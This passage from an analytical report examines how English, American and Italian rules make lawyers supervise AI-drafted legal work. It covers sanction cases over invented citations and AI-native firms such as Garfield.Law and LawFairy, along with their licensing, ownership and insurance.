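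The label also affects how lawyers think about their duties. The SRA's code of conduct requires solicitors to supervise "others" who provide legal services, and separately to provide a competent service. A supervisor who checked a sensible sample of a paralegal's work can at least show that she supervised effectively if the paralegal sends a bad letter, whereas a bad letter sent by her AI tool is her own work. But firms still need a plan for supervising a system that selects facts and weighs authority, since those are the choices for which they developed supervision, and a firm that calls its agent a tool might conclude that it needs no such plan.

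*Mazur* does not settle Datoo's question of whether a lawyer is conducting the litigation if her review is only nominal. Brick Court Chambers reads the ruling as allowing unauthorised people to take steps in litigation without express instructions in each case. By analogy, a lawyer might direct a case by designing the system that runs it. But a lawyer carrying on litigation must direct and control it as well as take responsibility for it. If she could not predict or explain what the system would do next, she would struggle to show that she was directing or controlling the case.

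### What the English regulator expects

The SRA (2026) published new supervision guidance on 12 June. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the guidance grew from nine pages to 24. The SRA's *Effective supervision* offers solicitors two ways to show that they directed a case. They can give instructions on each matter, or design a process that sets out a standard approach and requires staff to escalate anything non-standard. The SRA also expects them to record their reasons for the design.

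A work process with an escalation rule is very close to an AI workflow with a playbook. One of the SRA's fictional case studies shows how such a process can fail. Six paralegals advise home buyers using a detailed template for one developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals do not realise they need to read the leases as well. The partner in charge looks at their work only when they ask for help. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years, and a tribunal fines it £15,000. An AI agent with an outdated playbook could repeat this mistake much faster. The escalation rule would not catch it, because every lease would look standard to the agent.

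In another example, a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals on high-volume work and looks at their work only every few months. The SRA would not consider this effective supervision, because she sees so little of the work. AI can put a firm in the same position without anyone deciding to cut supervision. Suppose the solicitor reads 50 of the 500 letters her team sends each month. If an agent increases that to 5,000 letters and she still reads 50, the share she reads falls from one in ten to one in a hundred.

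How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If one AI system writes all the letters, a random sample of 50 reveals a mistake that appears in every letter. But it has only about a 40% chance of including a mistake that affects 1% of letters, and about a 5% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. These chances are much the same whether the team sends 500 letters a month or 5,000. However, until it is caught, a 1% error harms about five clients a month at the lower volume and 50 at the higher. A firm that expands its output with AI therefore needs a larger sample to limit the harm, even if the error rate stays the same.

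The SRA recommends that a sample include work the supervisee has not asked the supervisor to look at. This is good advice for AI too, because an agent escalates only what it recognises as unusual. For high-risk work, the SRA does not accept a small sample and expects firms to pay for enough supervision.

The SRA's guidance has only two short paragraphs on AI. In them, the SRA says that firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like in practice and ensure appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement, and that an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility. None of the case studies involves AI, and some of the general advice does not suit it well. For example, the SRA wants supervision always to include direct discussion, but a supervisor learns much less from discussing work with an AI system than with a paralegal.

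The SRA also lists signs that an unauthorised person has taken over a case, such as making substantive decisions about the proceedings or determining strategy. An AI agent may do both if people review its work only at final sign-off. If a paralegal did the same, the SRA would consider action against the paralegal, the solicitor and the firm, but with an agent it could act only against the people and the firm.

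The SRA's warning notice of 17 August raised two concerns about AI, one of which was false material in court papers and other documents. The SRA says solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. It cites *Cork v Smith*, the insolvency case in which two supervisors approved an invented rule. *Mazur*'s allowance for sampling therefore gives little protection to a solicitor who checks only some of the citations in a court filing.

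The other concern was confidentiality. The SRA cites a tribunal's remark that putting a client's letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The client may then permanently lose privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret. Reviewing the output does not protect against this harm, which can occur even if the answer is accurate.

New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount* says the SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Some came from senior judges, and others from solicitors reporting themselves. The ongoing investigations concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. Like Charlotin's database, the total is weak evidence of how often misuse happens.

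### What an American signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal trial court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who honestly believes the arguments but made no inquiry still breaches the rule. Her firm shares responsibility for a breach unless there are exceptional circumstances. Many state courts have similar rules.

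A Kansas patent case shows how widely Rule 11 can reach. One lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare two filings and did not check the citations. According to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*, his partners signed the filing without reading it or helping to prepare it, and a local lawyer reviewed it only briefly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) held that all five lawyers who signed had broken the rule. It imposed no further sanctions on one and punished the others in proportion to their roles. It fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case.

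Supervisors also have duties before anyone signs. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes. Under Rule 5.1, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that its lawyers follow the rules, and supervising lawyers must make similar efforts for the lawyers they oversee. Rule 5.3 extends these duties to the supervision of people who are not lawyers. In 2012 the Association changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made clear that it also covers outside services. The rule fits AI more easily than *Mazur* does, because a lawyer can supervise a service without deciding whether it is a delegate.

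The Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the policies. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state regulators draw on it. The law firm Duane Morris points out in *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) that none of a lawyer's duties pass to the software provider.

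Under Opinion 512, lawyers also may not rely on AI alone to advise a client, negotiate a client's claim or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgement. This limit is easy to satisfy on paper, because a lawyer who glances at the advice before sending it can say that AI did not act alone.

### *Leiske* and *Lnu*

Two 2026 cases show how American courts divide responsibility between the lawyer who signs, the staff who prepare the work, and the firm. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, as Krebs reported, a judge in Delaware fined a lawyer but not his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), he used it to draft and condense arguments in a brief, left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check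 the citations, and filed the brief in January without verifying the authorities himself.

The other side found fabricated quotations within five days. The partner admitted using AI, said a paralegal's review had missed the errors, and filed a corrected version. But this version only removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, 2026). The partner then criticised his opponents for telling the court about the errors before discussing them with him. The judge replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations.

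In her final ruling on 13 November, the judge fined the partner $2,500 and required him to pay it personally. She did not penalise the firm because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such errors. It had banned unapproved AI tools in March 2023, formed a working group in 2024 and adopted a detailed policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training by the time of the brief.

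The decision looks generous to the firm because the partner who bypassed its controls was among those best placed to understand them. He helped to lead the firm's work on AI and had trained colleagues. If he ignored the policy, others may too. But a firm can hardly prevent every partner from ignoring a clear rule, and making it pay regardless would weaken its reason to invest in training. Other courts have been less forgiving. According to Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026), a New York judge fined two lawyers $1,000 each over invented cases and quotations and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and costs.

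*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a California immigration firm where unlicensed law graduates did most of the work on briefs. A lawyer prepared the statement of facts, but the graduates chose the authorities and wrote the legal arguments. The firm's two supervising lawyers admitted that they did not normally check the graduates' citations. One brief for an asylum-seeking family cited two cases that did not exist and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them.

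When the lawyers discovered the false cases, they described them as typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but these did not support the argument. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The lawyers later accepted that the graduates had probably caused the errors by using AI without authorisation. They said the firm banned AI, but the court considered the ban irrelevant because it could not explain the errors.

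In June the court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in a filing. The court said the punishment was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour, and that a prompt admission might have led to a lighter one. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of the usual penalty for failing to check a junior's work.

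The fines were the same in both cases, but the courts disagreed on what a signing lawyer may delegate. The Delaware judge accepted that senior lawyers routinely and properly rely on others to check citations. Under that ruling, the signing lawyer must still make sure that someone has reviewed the authorities and that the authorities support the argument, and she is responsible if they don't. The Ninth Circuit requires the lawyer who files a brief to read the cited authorities herself. For the earlier brief with 40 citations, this would take her about ten hours, whether an associate or an AI system wrote it.

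That undermines part of Yuvaraj's argument about the cost of verification. In the Ninth Circuit, a partner who signs an associate's brief without reading the rulings is already breaking the rule, so the ten hours of checking were required before AI, and many firms had avoided them by trusting their juniors. The court's approach also prevents the signing lawyer from taking less care because a colleague has already checked, as the partner and senior associate did in *Cork v Smith*. But someone has to pay for the signing lawyer's time, which could be a serious problem for clients of an immigration firm.

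Some firms have chosen a policy closer to Delaware's. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a policy that one firm adopted in September 2025 after suspected AI hallucinations in a lawyer's filings. It requires every lawyer to check citations or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so. A lawyer who only confirms this with a colleague would meet the firm's policy but not the Ninth Circuit's standard.

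The Ninth Circuit also suggested that the firm's system may have broken the rules on supervision and on practising law without a licence. A lawyer may use an unlicensed person's preparatory work if it "merges" into the lawyer's own finished product, and the court thought that could not happen if no lawyer had read the cases. This test resembles Lady Justice Andrews' question about whether an employee truly acts for the solicitor, and it is also useful for AI. A partner who signs a competent AI draft has adopted it, but she has made it her own work only if she could explain and defend it without asking the AI.

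### Italy's limit on AI use

In Italy, Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, a general law on AI, allows members of the intellectual professions, including lawyers and accountants, to use AI only for instrumental and support activities. Their own intellectual work must predominate in the service they provide. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and complete language.

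A lawyer who asks a drafting assistant to shorten a letter is clearly within the limit. A lawyer who only signs off at the end is probably outside it, because the AI has made most of the choices before drafting. An agent with approval points is harder to classify. If the furniture company's partner edits the plan and chooses between the options, but the agent does everything else, it is unclear whether her work prevails.

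The answer depends on how one measures the work. If it is measured by time, the lawyer's share will nearly always be larger, because an agent can finish in half an hour what she then spends an hour reading, and the limit would permit almost anything. The limit would be a real constraint if the work were measured by the importance of the choices, but nobody can tell from a finished letter who made them. An Italian regulator would need records of how the lawyer and the AI produced the letter, much like those the SRA asks solicitors to keep.

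The duty to inform clients is easier to enforce, because a lawyer either told the client or did not. Once informed, the furniture company could ask what its partner had read and decided herself. But a client who cannot judge the quality of legal work will also struggle to judge whether the lawyer used AI well, so disclosure cannot replace supervision.

### Answerability or limits

England and the United States mostly let lawyers delegate what they like but hold them responsible for the result. The advantage is that nobody has to define in advance which tasks AI may do. The rules can stay the same as the systems improve, and a lawyer who has tested a tool thoroughly can rely on it more than one who has not.

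The weakness is that lawyers answer for an error only if someone discovers it. Courts have punished invented citations because opponents and judges can look them up. Omissions, which were much more common in Drozdov and colleagues' test, are harder to discover. If the furniture company's lawyer never mentions the possible discount, no court will punish anyone. A limit on delegation could help because it applies to all work, whether or not someone later complains.

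But a limit can also prevent clients from getting better work. In a study by Salinas and colleagues, professors usually preferred AI answers to those of their peers, so requiring a lawyer to redo such work would cost the client more and might make it worse. A limit set for today's systems could also quickly become outdated, since the share of long legal tasks that the best agents complete has risen sharply within months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers could be liable for declining to use AI, which a strict limit would require some of them to do.

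The two systems overlap in practice. Italian lawyers still answer to their clients for bad work. English law reserves some activities to authorised people, and Opinion 512 forbids leaving a lawyer's personal judgement to AI alone. The Ninth Circuit quotes guidance from California's state bar that professional judgement "cannot be delegated to generative AI". These American statements sound as strict as Article 13, but courts have enforced them mainly through lawyers' duty to check what they file.

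A better limit would reserve particular choices for the lawyer, instead of whole tasks. In another of the SRA's fictional examples, a solicitor supervises a team that handles low-value injury claims. Her staff may write to medical experts and summarise their reports, but she alone decides whether a report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. She chose this limit after considering her team's skills. The furniture company's partner could similarly let an agent build the chronology, search for rulings and draft the letter, while she frames the question and chooses the strategy with the client. She could relax the limit if tests showed that the agent made those choices well.

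Letting firms set their own limits is a problem because they save money by setting few. Regulators would have to inspect the limits before anything went wrong, which is at least possible because the SRA expects written reasons. The SRA can also attach conditions to the licences of new firms built around AI.

### When the lawyer in charge has no control

The three lawyers in *Leiske* and *Lnu* had control and failed to use it. The Delaware partner chose the tool, knew that his firm had not approved it for general use, and could have read the cases. The California lawyers designed a process in which no licensed person read the cases. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's drunk driver, all three were responsible because of an earlier choice. Answerability might also just give a firm someone to blame, as in Datoo's comparison of the lawyer to a fuse, but that comparison describes these lawyers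 poorly.

The worry is much more serious for a salaried solicitor whose firm gives her 200 AI-drafted letters a day to approve. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has two minutes and 24 seconds for each. In that time she can spot a wrong name or an odd sentence, but she cannot read the file behind the letter. The SRA tells solicitors to consider whether they can exercise proper control before they accept a supervisory role, but she may lose her job if she refuses. Punishing her would do little to protect the next client, because her replacement would have no more time for each letter.

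The firm should answer first in such a case, since it decided how many letters she would review. English rules allow for this. The SRA's code for firms requires them to have effective systems for supervising clients' matters and makes their managers jointly responsible for compliance. In both of the SRA's fictional cases that end in a fine, the tribunal fines the firm. American courts could reach a similar result under Rule 11, which makes firms share responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional.

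*Leiske* shows that a firm can offer its policies, training and ban on unapproved tools in its defence. These are reasonable to ask about when a partner breaks the rules on his own brief, but they are much weaker evidence when the firm sets the pace of the work, because a firm could train every solicitor to review AI output carefully and still give none of them time to do it. A court or regulator should also ask how many items the solicitor had to approve, whether she could open the underlying documents, and whether she could stop the system without asking permission.

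Before the SRA issued its new guidance, the insurance broker Marsh advised firms, in *Responsibility, not activity*, to test whether they could show that a solicitor had really been in charge of each case. It recommended sign-off points for key steps, such as starting proceedings and settling, and better records of supervision. But a record that a solicitor approved 200 letters looks the same whether she read them or merely clicked. The record would be more informative if it also showed how long she had each letter open, which documents she consulted and how often she changed or rejected a draft.

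A firm that is responsible for its systems may still not understand them. If a vendor's engineers know that their tool skips long email attachments, professional regulators cannot discipline them for failing to tell the firm. The firm can require the vendor by contract to disclose known faults and important changes, and can test the tool itself. If it cannot find out what the tool leaves out, it should not make a solicitor solely responsible for catching the omissions.

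## Law firms built around AI: licensing, ownership and safeguards

An AI-native law firm designs its service around AI from the start, with lawyers supervising. Many such firms build their own software, which can help the solicitor who answers for a tool's faults know them as well as the engineers do. At the two English firms that rely most heavily on software, Garfield.Law and LawFairy, the founder is an experienced lawyer who also wrote some of the code.

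### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. It pursues unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a London commercial litigator, used to help his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase unpaid bills, and he and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built Garfield to do the same for anyone. Its users include sole traders, large companies, accountants and other law firms. The furniture company could use it against a shop that had not paid a £4,000 invoice for chairs, but not to get out of its supply contract.

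Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield pursues an unpaid invoice, taking no step until the user approves it. The user uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is still in time and uses the companies register to check whether the debtor is solvent. The user then chooses a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, checks the facts in the draft and approves it. If the debtor disputes the debt, Garfield drafts a response. It can also issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, and prepare the documents and written argument for trial.

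In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an interview from August 2025, Long explains that Garfield uses fixed rules in ordinary code to control what its language models may do. For example, the code, rather than a model, checks whether a claim exceeds £10,000 or is too old. The SRA also insisted that the system not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented rulings but leaves more ordinary mistakes. Long gives an example in which the system finds a company number on an invoice and wrongly treats it as the user's. Garfield shows users its interpretation so they can correct it.

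Someone with legal training has to check the system's output because users are much better at checking facts than law. A plumber knows who owes him money but probably not whether the letter claims the right rate of interest. At launch, Young personally checked every output, but the Law Gazette pointed out that this would not be viable if the system became widely used. Once he was confident in the results, he planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk. The SRA also required closer oversight during the launch phase, and Young said in the August interview that he was meeting the regulator every quarter. He is the firm's compliance officer, and its named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

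As of April 2026, a lawyer still checked each document that a language model had helped create, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). But Young said the lawyer rarely needed to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

Rare corrections could mean that the drafts are very good or that the checker's attention has slipped, and Garfield could plant mistakes to find out which. It could also ask a second lawyer whether the first one's changes were improvements. If the changes made letters worse more often than better, Young would be right. If Young stops checking most letters, he will still have to direct and control the claims to satisfy *Mazur*, and he could probably do that only by designing the system and choosing what to sample.

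### What Garfield has achieved so far

The firm's own figures are encouraging but don't include an error rate. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims, worth from about £30 to £10,000 each, and that Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. In Garfield AI's *Litigating AI*, Young describes a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform and £7.50 plus tax on one letter.

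Garfield's first trial took place on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, sued a client who owed her £7,000, and the client counterclaimed. Garfield produced her court documents, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* puts her Garfield fees at around £400. The barrister said the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, so the win shows that Garfield can prepare a case about disputed facts, but it is weak evidence of how Garfield would handle harder questions of law.

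Six hundred claims in 13 months is about two per working day. One lawyer can check the documents for that many, so Garfield has not yet handled enough claims to make supervision difficult.

According to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, almost all of Garfield's claims settled before a hearing, but a settlement doesn't show that the claim was right. A small business might pay a mistaken £300 demand because fighting it would cost more. If it ignores the claim, the court can give judgment by default without anyone checking the invoice. Both outcomes would appear in Garfield's figures as money recovered. To measure errors, someone would have to check a random sample of claims, including those that debtors paid at once, against the original invoices and contracts.

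### LawFairy

LawFairy helps people find out whether they qualify for a British visa, settlement or citizenship. The SRA authorised it in February 2026 and it opened in April. Its founder Raj Panasar, a former partner at two international law firms, learned to code and turned the immigration rules into a long series of tests.

LawFairy (2026) says generative AI only runs the interface, while fixed rules validated by lawyers produce every legal conclusion. The user answers structured questions, and the system compares the answers with the thresholds, time limits and conditions in the law. For £149 the user gets a report on eligibility, a checklist of evidence and the reasoning. The same answers always produce the same result, and each result can be traced to a rule. The Law Gazette calls this an apparent return to the "expert systems" of an earlier generation of AI.

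Suppose a route to settlement requires five years' residence with no more than 180 days abroad in any year. A woman who was away for 190 days enters her dates, and the system reports that she fails the absence test. Suppose the rules also let officials disregard days spent with a dying parent, and that this would bring her under the limit. The system will help her only if Panasar has coded that exception and a question prompts her to mention her dying mother. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may not recognise when the facts call for an exception or a discretion missing from the coded rules.

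Panasar says he and others, including immigration lawyers, tested the system thousands of times, and that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. Testing proves more here than it would for a language model, because the system will give the same answer to the same case unless someone changes a rule. But the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, and Panasar has to change the rules whenever a new statute or ruling changes the law. LawFairy's claim to carry no hallucination risk is fair for the step that applies the rules, but the system will still give the wrong answer if the facts entered are wrong, for example because a user misunderstood a question. Somebody needs to supervise the questions and the updates, even if nobody reads each report.

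Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that the firm flags for human input any case that depends on whether officials will believe the applicant, or on whether a refusal would interfere too much with family life. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the firm's first consumer case to reach a result. A Swiss man discovered that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one and connected him the same day with a solicitor, who found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application to approval. Correcting the human adviser's mistake took both the software and a solicitor, but this is a single case that the firm chose to publicise.

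### When a mistake costs someone the right to stay

If Garfield wrongly tells the furniture company that it is too late to claim £4,000, an insurer can repay what the company loses. But a woman may give up her job and leave the country if LawFairy wrongly tells her that she does not qualify for settlement, and compensation would not give her back the years she would have spent there.

Mistakes in immigration work are also harder to notice when they discourage people from applying. Someone wrongly assessed as ineligible will probably never apply, so nobody finds out that she would have succeeded, whereas someone assessed as eligible will complain if the Home Office, which decides these applications, refuses her. LawFairy could have a solicitor read a sample of its negative reports every month and telephone a few of the people who received them to check for relevant facts that the system's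 questions didn't cover.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what help people would otherwise get. Hogan Lovells (2026), which worked with LawFairy on a tool for undocumented children, estimates that about 215,000 such children live in the United Kingdom. Legal aid is generally unavailable for registering them as British, and a law centre involved in the project says the number of qualified advisers has been collapsing since 2010. According to *Assessing Eligibility for Immigration Legal Aid* (Summers, 2026), even people entitled to immigration legal aid may not get it. The children's tool asks questions in plain English and produces a report that advisers use to decide which cases to take further. For a child who would otherwise get no advice, a tool that is wrong 2% of the time is probably much better than nothing, provided that a "no" is not final, but it might be a worse option for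 someone who can afford a good immigration solicitor.

### AI-native firms for business clients

Firms that serve businesses mostly keep more lawyers in the process. Norm Law, which is tied to the software company Norm AI, does work that clients would otherwise give to large commercial firms. According to *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026), a company's legal department sends an email straight to an AI agent, which produces the first version of the work. A senior associate reviews and improves it before sending it to the client or the other side. A partner holds ultimate responsibility, and the firm charges by the deal. Its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, keeps the associates because he thinks having partners handle every task would waste the time that AI saves.

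Crosby, a New York firm, takes on smaller jobs. Its software marks up routine commercial contracts for growing companies, its lawyers check the result, and the firm charges by the document. Covenant, which advises investors, uses AI to answer about 150 questions about each investment document, and its lawyers can open the document and make a judgement when the AI flags an issue. This is quick but relies on the AI to flag the right issues. Pierson Ferdinand, which started in 2024 with 130 lawyers, has no associates, so its partners work directly with the AI tools.

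At Conclusive Legal, an English firm that opened in November 2026, a solicitor checks everything before it goes out. The firm charges fixed prices for litigation, such as £12,265 for a typical mid-sized case that goes to trial, plus the barrister's fee and other expenses. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says the AI found 151 of the 152 issues planted in a document (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026).

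That result is good but less conclusive than it sounds. One miss in 152 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the AI would miss at least one issue in about a quarter of documents containing ten. The test also included only issues that somebody had thought to plant, so it may not show whether the AI would catch a problem like the furniture company's, which came from a standard clause that looked fine.

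### How many matters one lawyer can supervise

Neither Norm Law nor Crosby appears to publish how many matters each of its lawyers supervises. The closest figure comes from Three Points Law, which advises technology start-ups. One of its founders told Wooff that a single lawyer there handles matters that would need a team of three or four at a big firm. That figure covers the staffing of each matter, so it doesn't show how many matters each lawyer oversees.

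The time each matter takes to review limits how many a lawyer can supervise. Suppose a lawyer has 30 hours a week for supervision. Nine in ten matters are routine and take her 15 minutes each to check, while one in ten is difficult and takes three hours of her own work. The average is 31.5 minutes, so she can supervise about 57 matters a week. The table shows what happens if the firm changes one of these figures.

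| Review of a routine matter | Share of difficult matters | Average time per matter | Matters per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10% | 31.5 minutes | 57 |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 22.5 minutes | 80 |
| None | 10% | 18 minutes | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 5% | 23.25 minutes | 77 |

Once AI drafting takes minutes, making it faster doesn't let the lawyer supervise more matters. Even if she stops checking routine matters, the difficult ones limit her to 100.

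The firm can also raise the number by sending her fewer difficult matters. That is progress if the AI now handles more of them well, but her workload and the firm's accounts would look the same if it had merely stopped identifying them as difficult. A client or regulator should therefore ask how the firm decides which matters are difficult.

Prices also limit review time. If a solicitor costs the firm £60 an hour, the entire price of Garfield's £7.50 letter would pay for seven and a half minutes of her time, and the entire price of its £2 reminder would pay for two. Young therefore cannot go on checking everything unless he raises his prices. A fixed fee can still allow for careful review if it is high enough. Conclusive charges £295 to review a document of up to ten pages, including a 15-minute call. At the same hourly cost, that would pay for more than four hours of reading after the call.

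Some clients are paying mainly for speed. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI-Native Law Firms Expand, Transforming a Century-Old Billing System* (2026), Norm AI's chief executive, John Nay, gives the example of a hedge fund that needs to know whether it may legally trade on some information. He says a traditional firm might take two weeks, by which time the opportunity has gone, while an AI-native firm could answer in 45 minutes and charge $200,000. That fee would pay for extensive review, but the lawyer has to finish checking within the 45 minutes, and a wrong answer could lead the client to trade illegally.

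### Control through ownership of the software

In England, outside investors may own law firms, and the regulator licenses the business they invest in. Garfield and Conclusive both have private investors. Most American states allow only lawyers to own a law firm, so investors there often use a management services organisation, or MSO. The lawyers own the firm, which practises law and collects the fees. The investors own the MSO, a separate company that charges the firm for running everything else, which may include the software.

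Sheppard's *AI Can Draft The Demand Letter* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, says that a management services organisation (MSO) that owns the software does not acquire the legal judgement exercised through it. That is the legal position, but the software can determine many of the choices that make up legal judgement, such as which documents an agent searches and which clauses count as standard. If the owner of a contract tool changes a setting so that it flags 5% of clauses instead of 10%, every lawyer who uses it sees half as many warnings, even though nobody has interfered in any client's case.

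California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 to protect lawyers from outside control. California's Assembly Bill 2305 covers "corporate legal funders", businesses that were created mainly to raise or manage capital and are involved in a litigation practice through ownership, services, financing or management. Under contracts made from 1 January 2027, a funder may not try to influence a lawyer's decisions about which clients to take, what strategy to follow or when to settle. It also may not control budgets in ways that could affect strategy. A client can sue both the lawyer and the funder for $10,000 per violation or three times the client's loss, whichever is greater. Legal 500's *California Restricts Corporate Investor Control Over Litigation Practices* (2026) points out that the law defines control to include "influencing", without qualification, so it might cover even an MSO that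 only advises or reports on such matters.

The California law leaves out much of AI-native practice. It does not apply to firms that only review contracts or close deals. A company that exists mainly to build software is probably not a corporate legal funder, even if its product shapes every case. An investor-backed MSO that provides the software may be one, however. A firm like Norm Law, which works on deals and is tied to a software company, would probably fall outside the law for both reasons.

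Illinois's House Bill 5487, in force since 7 August 2026, regulates the MSO itself. According to Sheppard, a covered MSO may not control the ownership or content of client records, or set productivity parameters for lawyers and allied legal staff. It also generally may not charge a share of the law firm's fees, revenue or profits. These rules come closer to covering the ways software can control a lawyer. A platform often stores the firm's files, and Sheppard warns that a platform that scores lawyers' output may fall within the ban on productivity parameters. In the example above, an MSO could not order the lawyer to get through 100 matters a week, but the ban would not stop her own partners from setting the same target.

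The rule on records could matter to firms that want their software to learn. Schmidtberger told Wooff that Norm's agents, as well as its humans, should keep learning about each client. This benefits a client while it stays with the firm, but a client that wants to leave needs to know who controls what the software has learned about it.

A similar split exists in England, where LawFairy Services Limited holds the licence and a separate, unlicensed company, LawFairy Limited, develops the technology and licenses it to the firm. This matters little while the lawyer who wrote the rules also leads the business. But if somebody else bought the software company, the licensed firm would be responsible for rules it did not write and might not be able to change.

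### Insurance

Every law firm that the SRA regulates must carry a minimum level of insurance, which is one of the clearest advantages of a licensed AI service over a general chatbot. Little is public about how insurers price or restrict cover for AI work. Panasar told Legal Futures that the SRA and the insurers became comfortable with LawFairy once they understood that the rules were built into the system and that its decisions were auditable. That is one founder's account, and LawFairy does not use a language model to make decisions. An insurer might reasonably be more cautious about a firm whose drafts vary from day to day.

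An insurer should also worry that one mistake can harm many clients. Suppose a debt-recovery system miscalculates a deadline and 2,000 clients each lose a claim worth £3,000, a total loss of £6 million. Professional insurance often treats losses from the same mistake as one claim with one limit. If that limit were £3 million, each client would get half their loss back. If 2,000 solicitors at different firms had each missed one deadline, their insurers would probably have paid every client in full. Minimum cover that is adequate for a small traditional firm may therefore be too low for a firm with equally few staff but thousands of clients.

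### Whether to license such firms

The best argument for licensing these firms is that many of their clients would otherwise have no lawyer. In small claims, the loser does not generally pay the winner's legal costs, so it is rarely worth hiring a solicitor to recover £3,000. Young cites surveys estimating that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion in small debts goes uncollected in England each year. Taquidir could not have afforded a traditional firm, but it was worth paying £400 to recover £7,000.

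People without a lawyer already use unlicensed AI, and most entries in Lee's list of suspected hallucinations in British courts involve litigants in person. If the SRA refused to license firms like Garfield, some of their clients would give up and others would turn to a chatbot, with no insurance and no solicitor responsible for the result.

Helping users can cost other people money. The business that Taquidir sued hired a solicitor and a barrister. Young presents this as proof that AI creates work for lawyers, but the defendant had to pay for it. That seems fair when the defendant owes the money, but when the invoice is wrong, a letter that costs £7.50 to send could cost its recipient hundreds of pounds to answer.

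The main argument against licensing is that one design fault can affect every client. If a traditional firm has 1,000 clients a year, each with an independent 1% chance of suffering a serious mistake, about ten will suffer one each year, and hardly ever more than 20. If an automated firm has the same number of clients, and its software has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms all of them, the average is also ten a year, but this comes from harming all 1,000 clients in about one year in 100 and none in the other years.

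The automated firm would have about a 95% chance of going five years without a serious mistake. A regulator that looked only at its record would think it far safer than the traditional firm. Garfield's good first year therefore provides little evidence about rare faults of this kind, and the SRA needs to examine the design and testing as well as the results.

One advantage of shared faults is that a firm can correct them for everyone at once. If LawFairy discovers that it coded a salary threshold wrongly, it can fix the rule, rerun every past case and write to each person whose answer changes. If solicitors at a traditional firm had each misread the threshold differently, the firm would have to reopen its files one by one. LawFairy could also test a change before it takes effect, by running old cases through the new rules and asking an immigration solicitor to read every case where the answer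 differs.

Releasing changes gradually would also help. If an automated firm with 1,000 clients gives a new version to 5% of them first, a fault found before the full release harms 50 people instead of 1,000. This suits debt recovery, where an angry debtor may reply within days. It works less well in immigration, where a refusal can take months and a person wrongly told "no" may never come back.

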